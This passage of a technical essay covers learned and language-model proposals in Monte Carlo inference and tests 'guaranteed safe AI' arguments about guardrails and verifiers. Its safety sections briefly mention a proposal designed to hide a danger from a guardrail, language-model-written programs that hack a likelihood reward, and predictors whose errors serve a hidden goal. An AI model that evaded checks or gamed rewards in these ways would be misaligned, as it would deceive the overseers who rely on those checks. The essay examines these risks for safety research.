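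Both versions average over data sets that the model generates. A sampler that fails on one data set in a thousand can pass, and the real data may be that one. The real data may also be unlike anything the model typically produces. In the cancer example, the approximation badly underestimated a coefficient for the real data, but the milder test showed no bias for that coefficient because the errors were symmetric across simulations.

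A chain can also start at the known value $x_0$. If $x_0$ lies in a region that the network misses, the chain rejects nearly every proposal, as in the two-state example, and this reveals the otherwise hidden failure. But each simulated data set gives only one such state, and real data give none. The planted colourings of Ciarella and colleagues are a rare case where researchers can construct a true state for the target they actually want to sample.

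### Are learned proposals worse than hand-made ones?

Conventional chains miss regions too. A random-walk chain that starts near one peak tends to stay there and can look well mixed throughout. Gu, Lakatos and Hamis point out that even more advanced samplers sometimes miss well-separated peaks. Nicoli and colleagues describe the neural version as the same problem moved from sampling to training. The network may already have lost a region before the sampling run starts.

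There is good evidence that learned proposals can do better than local moves, notably from the field experiments of Grenioux and colleagues and the quantum-state calculations of Ledinauskas and Anisimovas. A sampler that alternates network proposals with local moves can still find anything the local moves would have found alone, though it has less computing time for them.

But learned proposals have their own disadvantages. Training can remove regions that a network covered at first, as He, Du and colleagues (2025) found. Missing regions can also be harder to detect. When a local chain gets stuck, the region it explores depends on where it started, so several scattered starts often reveal the problem. A network's omission affects every chain that uses it, so chains that rely on the network alone will agree with one another unless one happens to start in the missing region.

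A learned proposal is often safer than a single local chain, especially if it was trained on forward KL with samples from every region. It is riskier than parallel tempering or a cluster algorithm such as Wolff's, where these work, because their ability to move between regions does not depend on what a network learned.

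## Language models as proposals

A large language model meets the basic requirements for a proposal because it is an autoregressive network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can also propose things that the networks described so far could not, such as a whole computer program or a scientific hypothesis. In some applications, the language model only supplies proposals and an explicit probability model scores them, but in many others the language model also defines the target.

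### Proposing scientific models

In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) introduce ModelSMC, which uses SMC to search for simulator programs that explain experimental data. Each particle is a program. Every round starts by resampling the programs if the ESS is low. Each program is then either kept unchanged, with a fixed probability, or revised by a language model (usually Claude Sonnet 4.6). The language model is given the program's recent ancestors and written feedback on how well they fit the data. Finally, ModelSMC weights each program by an estimate of its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over the program's unknown parameters.

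One of the three tasks is to extend the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of how nerve cells fire, with extra ion channels that would explain recordings from real neurons. Each run generated about 150 new programs. In nine of ten runs, the top-ranked type of extension was the same slow potassium current.

Wahl and colleagues also tested a version that repeatedly revises a single program, and FunSearch+, an evolutionary search. The table gives the median negative log likelihood of the best program over ten runs (lower is better).

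| Task | ModelSMC | Single program | FunSearch+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −45,835 | −57,028 | −48,794 |
| Neuron | 256.0 | 243.3 | 254.6 |
| Kidney | 42.9 | 36.5 | not applicable |

They describe the methods as comparable, but the single program had the best median on every task, so keeping a population did not help find better programs. The population does provide weights for comparing rival explanations, but these are useful only if they are roughly right.

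Write $m$ for a new program, $h$ for its ancestors and $x$ for the data. The exact weight is

$$w = p(x \mid m)\;\frac{p(m \mid h)}{q(m \mid h, \text{feedback})},$$

and ModelSMC leaves out the fraction because nobody can compute it for this proposal. As a result, it counts the data more than once. Suppose two programs are equally plausible beforehand and the data are four times as probable under the first, so that its posterior probability is 80 percent. A language model that has read the feedback may already propose the first program 80 percent of the time. Weighting by the likelihood alone then raises its share to 94 percent. Programs that survive unchanged have a similar problem, because they receive the full likelihood again after each resampling. The ranking of the ion channels may well be right, but the weights probably make it look too certain, and more particles would not change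 that.

Wahl and colleagues prove convergence only for an idealised sampler with exact likelihoods and a proposal that can generate every program with positive posterior probability. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the second condition for a language model. If it fails, even the idealised sampler converges only to the posterior restricted to the programs the language model can generate.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models human learning with a similar sampler, in which a language model revises a small pool of hypotheses as new evidence arrives.

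### One hypothesis, many phrasings

A language model can phrase the same hypothesis in many ways, so the probability that it proposes a given hypothesis is hard to compute even when the probability of every token is known. Suppose two hypotheses fit the data equally well and an explicit prior gives them equal probability. The language model proposes each half the time, but it has ten phrasings for the first, each with probability 0.05, and only one for the second. A sampler that divides by the probability of the phrasing gives each draw of the first hypothesis ten times the weight of a draw of the second. Its estimate of the first hypothesis's posterior probability therefore converges to 91 percent instead of 50.

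*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) avoids this by defining the prior over phrasings as well. The task is to recover a hidden Python function from examples of its inputs and outputs. The prior $p_0$ is the language model's distribution over program texts given the starting examples, and the proposal $q_t$ is the same model's distribution after later examples are added to the prompt. A program text $s$ that reproduces every example gets the weight $p_0(s)/q_t(s)$, and any other gets zero. The sampler then groups programs that behave identically on a fixed sample of inputs and sums the weights in each group. A function with ten phrasings has its prior probability spread over the same ten texts, so the weights add up correctly.

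Language models often write better programs if they reason in text first, but this also complicates the weighting, because the probability of the program is then a sum over every piece of reasoning that could have led to it. Chan and Cotterell approximate the weights by using the probability of the code alone, ignoring the reasoning and the temperature setting that controls how random the model's choices are. One can also weight the entire output, including the reasoning, much as diffusion samplers weight whole paths. In Chan and Cotterell's tests, the two kinds of weight performed about equally well, and both needed significantly fewer examples than giving every consistent program the same weight.

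At each step, their sampler queries the correct output for the input expected to be most informative. It stops when one group holds more than half the weight. They compared it with an agent in which the language model chooses the inputs and when to stop, using 1,114 functions, six language models and five random seeds. With ten starting examples, replacing the agent with the sampler raised accuracy from 0.113 to 0.332 for Olmo3-7B and from 0.299 to 0.415 for Qwen2.5-32B, but lowered it from 0.264 to 0.226 for Ministral-8B. The agent could also check twice whether its program was correct, and the sampler could not, so the sampler's gains are not due to extra help.

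Chan and Cotterell repeat the familiar claim that the quality of the proposal "affects practical efficiency but not the guarantees for the exact posterior". They add that a finite sample can miss the right group, or that a wrong group can pass the halfway mark first. The second failure is common because the language models are overconfident. The group with the largest prior share is right far less often than that share implies. Importance weights cannot correct this, since the prior is part of the target and only the check against the examples is explicit.

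### Text that must satisfy a constraint

The language model plays an even larger part in the target when the task is to generate text with some required property. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, treat such tasks as posterior inference. The target is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\Phi(x)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is the language model's distribution over texts and $\Phi$ is a score. For a grammar, $\Phi$ is 1 if the text is valid and 0 if it is not.

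The usual way to enforce a grammar is to block, at every step, the tokens that would break it. Every text is then valid, but the texts appear in the wrong proportions. Suppose the model starts with A 80 percent of the time and with B 20 percent, and its next token is valid with probability 0.05 after A and 0.8 after B. Only 20 percent of the model's valid texts start with A, since $0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$ and $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Blocking produces A 80 percent of the time, because both first tokens are allowed and the sampler then forces a valid continuation. Weighting texts that start with A by 0.05 and those that start with B by 0.8 corrects the proportions. The sampler already has these weights, because each is the total probability of the tokens it did not block.

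Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, build this correction into SMC. Fast checks such as a grammar restrict the proposal. Slower ones, such as running the unfinished code to look for errors, enter only through the weights. With ten particles, they obtained these scores, which measure drug-likeness for the molecules and accuracy for the other tasks:

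| Task | Language model alone | SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a goal in a planning language | 0.063 | 0.419 |
| Designing molecules | 0.132 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Database queries | 0.531 | 0.620 |

Much of the gain came from the slow checks, which contain information the language model alone did not have. For the planning task, the check simulates a known correct plan and tests whether the result fits the proposed goal. Resampling improved three of the tasks. Correcting the weights made a smaller difference, though it never reduced accuracy. On three tasks, SMC did at least as well as importance sampling with ten times as many particles.

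Ten particles are very few for an asymptotic guarantee. Under Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, which Loula and colleagues cite, ten draws are enough for importance sampling only if the KL divergence is at most about 2.3, or an average of 0.023 per token in a text of 100 tokens. Resampling can let ten particles handle a larger divergence, but only if the scores of unfinished texts are a good guide to the finished ones.

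### Twisted SMC for text

Some scores make sense only for a finished text, for example a classifier's verdict on whether a story is toxic. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to supply the twist functions $\psi_t$ that look-ahead samplers use. The network estimates the average final score over the language model's continuations of an unfinished text. It also gives a proposal for the next token $s_t$,

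$$q(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1}) \propto p(s_t \mid s_{1:t-1})\;\psi_t(s_{1:t}),$$

which is practical because the network can score every possible next token at once. Training raises the twist on the beginnings of texts drawn from the target and lowers it on beginnings drawn from the current twisted distribution. This reduces the forward KL divergence at every length, so that the sampler is less likely to discard a beginning that would have turned out well.

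In one test, a small language model had to generate stories that a classifier rated toxic with more than 99 percent probability. Drawing an exact sample by rejection could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the language model generally found no such story. SMC with learned twists worked given enough particles. Using the twists in the proposal as well reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made little difference.

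In another test, the task was to generate 15 tokens that lead into a given ten-token ending. A proposal trained directly on forward KL did best, with an average forward KL of 4.9. The average was 8.9 for the proposal from Zhao and colleagues' twists and 14.1 for one trained on reverse KL with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. If the log weights are concentrated, these values mean that very roughly 130, 7,000 and 1.3 million draws are needed, respectively.

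This task also allows a check that most scientific problems do not. If the language model writes all 25 tokens, the first 15 are an exact sample from the target for the last 10. SMC alone gives a lower bound on $\log Z$, and Zhao and colleagues show that with an exact sample it can also give an upper bound. The gap between the two bounds limits how far the sampler's output can be from the target. However, both bounds hold only on average over repeated runs. A single run can still miss a large error, because an exact sample falls in a region holding a tenth of the target's probability only one time in ten.

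### Exact sampling from an opaque target

Twisted SMC keeps its long-run guarantee here, but Zhao and colleagues' target is the product of a language model's probabilities and the score of a second neural network, a classifier. If the classifier wrongly scores a harmless story as toxic, a better sampler produces that story more reliably. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) builds its targets from several language models, which adds further opaque components.

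An explicit constraint gives a guarantee that holds for finite samples. If invalid texts have weight zero, the sampler never returns one, even with ten particles. But the relative probabilities of the valid texts still come from the language model. Suppose two database queries pass every check, the language model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and only the second answers the user's question. Even a perfect sampler restricted to these two returns the wrong query 75 percent of the time.

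Researchers have to measure how well such a target agrees with the right answer. Loula and colleagues did this by grouping outputs with the same meaning and comparing each group's share of the weight with its score. The correlation was about 0.8 for three of the tasks but only 0.37 for data-science code.

### Speculative decoding

There is one widely used method in which a neural proposal really does affect speed alone. A large language model is slow because it normally runs once for every token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single run. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) gives the rule. Let $p$ be the large model's distribution for the next token and $q$ the small model's. The sampler accepts a drafted token $y$ with probability

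$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right),$$

and after a rejection it draws a replacement from the leftover distribution, which is proportional to $\max(0,\, p - q)$.

Suppose the large model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the small model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The small model drafts A 40 percent of the time, and the sampler always accepts it. It drafts B 60 percent of the time, and the sampler accepts half of these drafts, so 30 percent of all drafts are accepted as B and 30 percent are rejected. The leftover probability is $0.7 - 0.4 = 0.3$ for A and zero for B, so the sampler replaces every rejected draft with A. A is therefore sampled with probability $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$ and B with probability 0.3, the same as under the large model.

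The same argument works for any number of tokens. The sampler drafts and accepts $y$ with probability $\min(p(y), q(y))$, and the leftover distribution supplies the rest of $p(y)$. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from single tokens to whole texts. When the sampler drafts several tokens together, it keeps those before the first rejection and discards the rest, so each kept token follows the large model's distribution given the text before it.

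The proposal can give zero probability to tokens that the large model might produce. If the small model always drafts B, the sampler accepts it 30 percent of the time and otherwise returns A, so the output still follows the large model's distribution. Importance sampling with that proposal would never draw A. *Look Back, Draft Ahead* (2026) relies on this case because its method drafts a single fixed continuation. The choice of draft may depend on anything except the random numbers used to sample from the large model. The code must also use the actual drafting probabilities. If the code assumed 0.5 and 0.5 in the first example, it would return A only 64 percent of the time.

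A bad draft still slows sampling. The acceptance probability is one minus the total variation distance between $p$ and $q$, as *TVP* (2026) notes, which is 0.7 in the example. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each is accepted independently with this probability, one run of the large model yields 2.8 tokens on average, including the one that the sampler always adds at the end. With an acceptance probability of 0.3, it yields 1.4. Even if the sampler rejects every drafted token, each run still produces one correct token and loses only the time spent on drafting and checking.

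This works because the large model supplies the exact, normalised probability of every possible next token, so the sampler can compute the leftover distribution and draw from it directly. When text must satisfy a constraint, the probability of the next token depends on how many of its continuations satisfy that constraint, which requires a sum over too many texts to compute. The same difficulty rules out the method for most scientific posteriors.

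The rule can also target a distribution other than the large model's for each token. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (2024) uses targets that combine the small and large models, including "lossy" versions that relax the match to the large model. The sampler is still exact for the new target, but because the small model helps define that target, its errors can affect the text as well as the speed.

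## What the correction step is worth as a safety assurance

Speculative decoding puts an unreliable network to work without any risk to the result. Some researchers hope to build far more ambitious AI systems on a similar division of labour, with a readable model of the world, a proof for the inference method, and an opaque network that only makes inference faster. The safety argument for such a system runs as follows:

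1. The model is an explicit probabilistic program, so people can state exactly what it means.
2. Mathematicians have proved that the inference rule converges to the model's posterior.
3. The neural network enters only as a proposal.
4. Therefore the network's opacity can affect how long inference takes, but not the answer.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument fits the programme of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wants to replace black-box deep learning with "well-founded" AI. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he says the term means a rigorous understanding of how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. In his talk slides *Safe AI* (2023), he proposes building such systems on probabilistic programming languages or something equally precise, with well-defined components and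 verified software.

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of the new monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty. It began as a probabilistic program that took a few minutes to write, but in operation it may handle hundreds of thousands of random variables. People can read a model that short. Inference is the hard part, and a learned proposal could help with it.

In the same essay, Russell expects deep learning to play a different role, connecting such systems to raw perceptual data. His technical work is closer to the argument. Schmidt Sciences' project page, *Stuart Russell*, lists a 2023 paper he co-authored on SMC with probabilistic programs as proposals. He and three others also wrote the 2018 paper on reusable neural proposals for graphical models.

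*From Word Models to World Models*, a 2023 paper on translating ordinary language into probabilistic programs, names neural proposals as a promising way to scale up inference. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, note that a trained network can guide SMC and then learn from the resulting samples. Dalrymple works at ARIA, the British research agency that runs the Safeguarded AI programme.

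*AI and World Models* (2026) comes closest to making the full argument. It claims that verifying a Bayesian inference is easier than creating one, so networks can generate candidate inferences and Monte Carlo integration can verify them reliably. Nobody appears to have published the complete argument, so anyone assessing it has to assemble it from these parts.

### Testing the premises

An explicit program has a precise meaning, but it may still be wrong about the world. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that engineers verify ordinary software against a known model of the machine, whereas an AI system operates in an environment that its designer knows only partly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can include this uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that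 is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37 percent. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer readable models, but better sampling does not correct a model's false assumptions.

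People may be unable to write an accurate model of a system as complicated as an economy by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the probabilistic programs. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026), which the Safeguarded AI programme supported, concerns a danger of this approach. If the training reward depends on how much probability a program assigns to the data, a faulty program can earn a high score without describing the data any better. For example, a program that assigned probability 0.9 to heads and also 0.9 to tails would score higher than a valid model of a fair coin on every sequence of tosses. A sampler that compared the two programs would converge to a distribution that favours the faulty one.

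Networks can also be part of the target in less obvious ways. Dalrymple and colleagues allow safety specifications to use neural components for concepts that are hard to define by hand. The correction step then preserves the errors of those components, as it does when a language model defines the target. It also preserves the errors of a perception network whose labels serve as observations in the model. For that network to serve only as a proposal, the model has to account for the raw image itself, as the Captcha program does.

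Proofs about an inference algorithm don't rule out errors in the code that implements it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* describes his proposal for software that writes inference algorithms for a given probabilistic model and provides formal proofs of their mathematical properties. Aiken argued that testing can hardly verify such systems, partly because they seem to degrade gracefully when the code contains errors. The wrong window factor in the gravitational-wave likelihood, which went unnoticed while the results looked good, supports his argument. Formal verification could give much more assurance that the code implements the algorithm correctly, but it would have to cover the network's density calculation and any retraining during the run, because mistakes in either can change the distribution to which the sampler converges.

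Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion follows only for unlimited computation. A comparison with mathematical proof shows why. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points out that people can check a proof whether or not the system that wrote it is aligned with human interests. If an opaque network writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it. A probability model can score each proposed explanation just as strictly, but a posterior probability depends on *all* explanations, including those the network never proposed. *AI and World Models* recommends repeating the integration with many different changes of variables as a cross-check. This can expose some errors, but the repetitions may all miss the same region.

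### The verifier scale

The design that Dalrymple and colleagues call "guaranteed safe" AI has a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification in that model. They rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 to 3 | Tests: improvised, standardised, or partly randomised |
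| 4 and 5 | An automated search for failures, without or with access to the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that converges in the limit |
| 7 | The same, combined with a search that looks first where problems are most likely |
| 8 | In addition, a bound on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | Such a bound, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

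In their view, strong guarantees require Level 8 or above. A sampler with a neural proposal and a correction step is at Level 6. If its designers train the network to propose dangerous cases first, it arguably reaches Level 7. Better training alone cannot take it to Level 8, because Level 8 requires a formula for how much the sampler has left uncovered.

The scale rests on judgement rather than proof, and their formal definition of guaranteed safe AI is more lenient. The definition accepts an asymptotic guarantee, so a corrected sampler could meet it without providing what they call a strong guarantee. No revision of the scale seems to have appeared since 2024. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current quantitative and formal methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, although further work may lead to practical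 techniques.

### Three senses of "correct"

Suppose a *guardrail*, software that blocks risky actions, allows an action only if the posterior probability of serious harm is below one in 1,000. One possible explanation of the data would make a certain action harmful. That explanation has a posterior probability of 1 percent, so the guardrail should block the action, but the network proposes it only once in a million draws. The sampler's answer can be correct in three different senses:

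| Sense of "correct" | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| In the limit | The estimated probability of harm approaches 1 percent |
| Within a stated error at a stated budget | After 10,000 draws, the estimate is within 2 percentage points of the truth with probability 0.99 |
| For the decision taken now | After 10,000 draws, the guardrail wrongly allows the action with probability 0.99 |

These statements are all true. The limit holds for every network that meets the conditions of the convergence theorems. The statement about the error holds because the sampler usually returns zero, which is only 1 percentage point off. But nobody could have derived that statement without already knowing about the missing explanation, and an error of 2 points is too large to be useful when the threshold is a tenth of a point.

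A poor estimate can also lead to the right decision. If the threshold were 5 percent, the guardrail would correctly allow the action even though the sampler had missed the harmful explanation. But to rely on that decision, the guardrail's users would need to know that the missing probability was below 5 percent.

Such a bound has to come from something other than the network. Suppose the likelihood never exceeds $\ell$. The posterior density is then at most $K = \ell/Z$ times the prior density, so a set of harmful explanations with posterior probability $h$ has a prior probability of at least $h/K$. If $n$ independent draws from the prior include no harmful explanation, then with 95 percent confidence

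$$h \le \frac{3K}{n},$$

because a larger $h$ would have produced at least one harmful draw with a probability of about 0.95 or more. For $K = 10$, it takes 30,000 draws without a harmful one to show that $h$ is below one in 1,000. In the earlier problem with five precise measurements, $K$ is about 10 billion, and the number of draws rises to 30 trillion. Since $Z$ is usually unknown, a user would also have to replace it with a lower bound, which increases $K$ further.

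This formula does not depend on the network. In a defensive mixture, only the draws from the prior count towards the bound. Draws from the network may well turn up a harmful explanation sooner, but if they turn up none, they do not strengthen a guarantee that has to hold for every network.

Some bounds need no random draws. In the coin example, $\gamma(x) = x$ after one toss that came up heads. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals and use the smallest and largest values of $x$ in each, the area under $\gamma$ above 0.7 must be between 0.24 and 0.27, and the area below 0.7 between 0.21 and 0.28. The posterior probability that the chance of heads exceeds 0.7 is therefore between 0.46 and 0.57, a range that contains the exact answer of 0.51. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022) covers guaranteed bounds for probabilistic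 programs. A network could suggest which intervals to divide further, and its quality would affect only how quickly the bounds tighten. The safety argument would hold after any amount of computation, but with a regular grid the number of intervals grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

### Rare outcomes with high stakes

A small missed region matters most when it contains an outcome with an enormous loss. Suppose an action gains one unit but has a one in 10,000 chance of losing a million. The expected loss of 100 units far outweighs the gain, so the action is a bad idea. A sampler that misses the harmful outcome still gets every other probability almost exactly right. The training signal for correcting this omission is weak, because proposing that outcome 1,000 times too rarely adds only about 0.0007 to the forward KL divergence.

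One remedy is to train the network to look for harm. If $f(x)$ is the loss under explanation $x$, the ideal proposal for estimating the average loss is proportional to $\pi(x)f(x)$, which favours explanations that are plausible and high in loss. A network trained this way might need only a few draws to find a harmful outcome that an ordinary proposal would miss in a million. Anyone can check that outcome against the model, but if the network finds nothing, a harmful outcome may still exist.

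Some proposed guardrails are especially sensitive to omissions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive bounds on the probability of harm under the true but unknown theory of the world. In one version, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that the theory predicts. It then selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction as the bound. Here is an example with three theories:

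| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.0090 |

The guardrail selects theory C, so the bound is 0.90. If a sampler misses C, the guardrail selects B, and the bound falls to 0.02. This 1 percent omission reduces the bound by a factor of 45, but it reduces the average predicted harm by a factor of only about four, from 0.012 to 0.003.

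Bengio and colleagues (2024) state that the bounds require a prior that gives the true theory some weight and enough computation to approximate the posterior. This version also assumes independent observations from a fixed source, and it is guaranteed to hold only after an unknown number of them. It is therefore asymptotic in data as well as computation.

Random errors tend to cancel over repeated runs, but every run and every copy of a system that relies on the same network shares that network's omissions. The omitted outcomes may also be the ones that matter most. Disasters are rare in most training data, and someone who wanted to hide a particular danger could design a proposal that almost never produces it. The limit theorems would still apply to that proposal, but for any fixed amount of computation, its designer could make the danger as hard to find as they liked.

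### Omission and invention

Defenders of the correction step can reply that it still prevents a network from making things up. If the network keeps proposing an explanation that the model considers absurd, each draw receives a tiny weight. The earlier bound on overestimates of $Z$ extends to any set of explanations $A$. If $\hat\gamma(A)$ is the sum of the weights of the draws in $A$, divided by the total number of draws, and $\gamma(A)$ is the true unnormalised mass of $A$, then for every network and every number of draws

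$$\Pr\big(\hat\gamma(A) \ge k\,\gamma(A)\big) \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

A network can thus make a sampler overestimate this mass a hundredfold in at most 1 percent of runs. No similar bound applies to underestimates. An uncorrected network lacks even the bound on overestimates, and can assign full confidence to a made-up answer in every run.

The final answer can contain errors other than omissions, because users normally see normalised probabilities. If the draws miss a share $m$ of the target, the probabilities of the remaining explanations grow by a factor of $1/(1-m)$ on average. When $m$ is 0.99, explanations that together have a true probability of 1 percent appear to have 100 percent. If every proposed explanation is bad, the least bad one can receive nearly all the weight. An explicit constraint that gives invalid answers zero weight avoids part of this problem, because a sampler with only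 invalid draws then returns nothing.

Overestimates also occur when a sampler first reaches a region that the network neglects, as in the earlier two-state example. In the guardrail example, a single draw of the harmful explanation would raise its estimated probability from 0 to about 0.5. Blocking the action would still be right, but the estimate would be far too high.

When a corrected sampler finds a harmful explanation, people can examine it and check its score under the model, but they learn much less when it finds none. Designers of a guardrail could therefore use the sampler to veto actions and require other evidence before approving any.

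More computation makes a corrected answer more accurate, which is an advantage over an uncorrected network, but the improvement may come too late. In the guardrail example, going from 10,000 to 100,000 draws reduces the chance of missing the harmful explanation only from 99 to 90 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent takes three million draws, and the user is unlikely to see any sign in the first 100,000 that more are needed.

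### Estimating the posterior directly

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors are pursuing an alternative called Scientist AI, in which a network learns to estimate the posterior itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a Predictor that takes a question in natural language and estimates the probability of an answer, given a fixed dataset and a prior. The Predictor can answer immediately or average over intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, suggested by a second model called the Explainer. The paper describes the Explainer as a learned proposal model, but the Predictor itself judges whether those statements are true, so there is no explicit density, independent of the network, that could correct the Predictor's errors.

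Dalrymple and colleagues expect a network trained to estimate a posterior over theories to converge as its size or training time increases, just as SMC converges with more samples. But this direct estimator also needs a sufficiently flexible network and training that finds the best solution, whereas a corrected sampler can converge even with a fixed, mediocre network.

Experience with amortised inference suggests that training often leaves the network inaccurate. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) attributes systematic errors to networks getting stuck in a local optimum, where the part that summarises the data and the part that infers the answer fail to improve together. According to *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), the estimates can be highly inaccurate with too few simulations or if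 the model is wrong.

The direct approach also has advantages. It does not require an explicit likelihood for theories expressed in natural language, and a network may recognise patterns that lead it to a good explanation no search has reached. It is also fast, as amortised inference usually is.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such Predictors should be rare among the networks that training could produce, and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Under assumptions about both points, they prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Their safety argument is not based on accuracy at a given budget. It addresses the danger of a system whose errors serve a hidden goal, which the correction step does not address directly.

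Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. Missing an explanation for lack of computation can be such a mistake, so neither their argument nor an asymptotic correction covers it. Such mistakes may also be hard to tell apart from coordinated ones. A Predictor that lacks one important explanation would underestimate harm on every question where that explanation matters, so its errors would look coordinated even though it had no goal. The bound is reassuring about such cases only if they are as rare as Bengio and colleagues expect deliberate-looking failures to be.

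Gravitational-wave astronomers can correct this kind of network because they have an explicit likelihood. For most statements in natural language, the only available likelihood would come from another network or from the Predictor itself.
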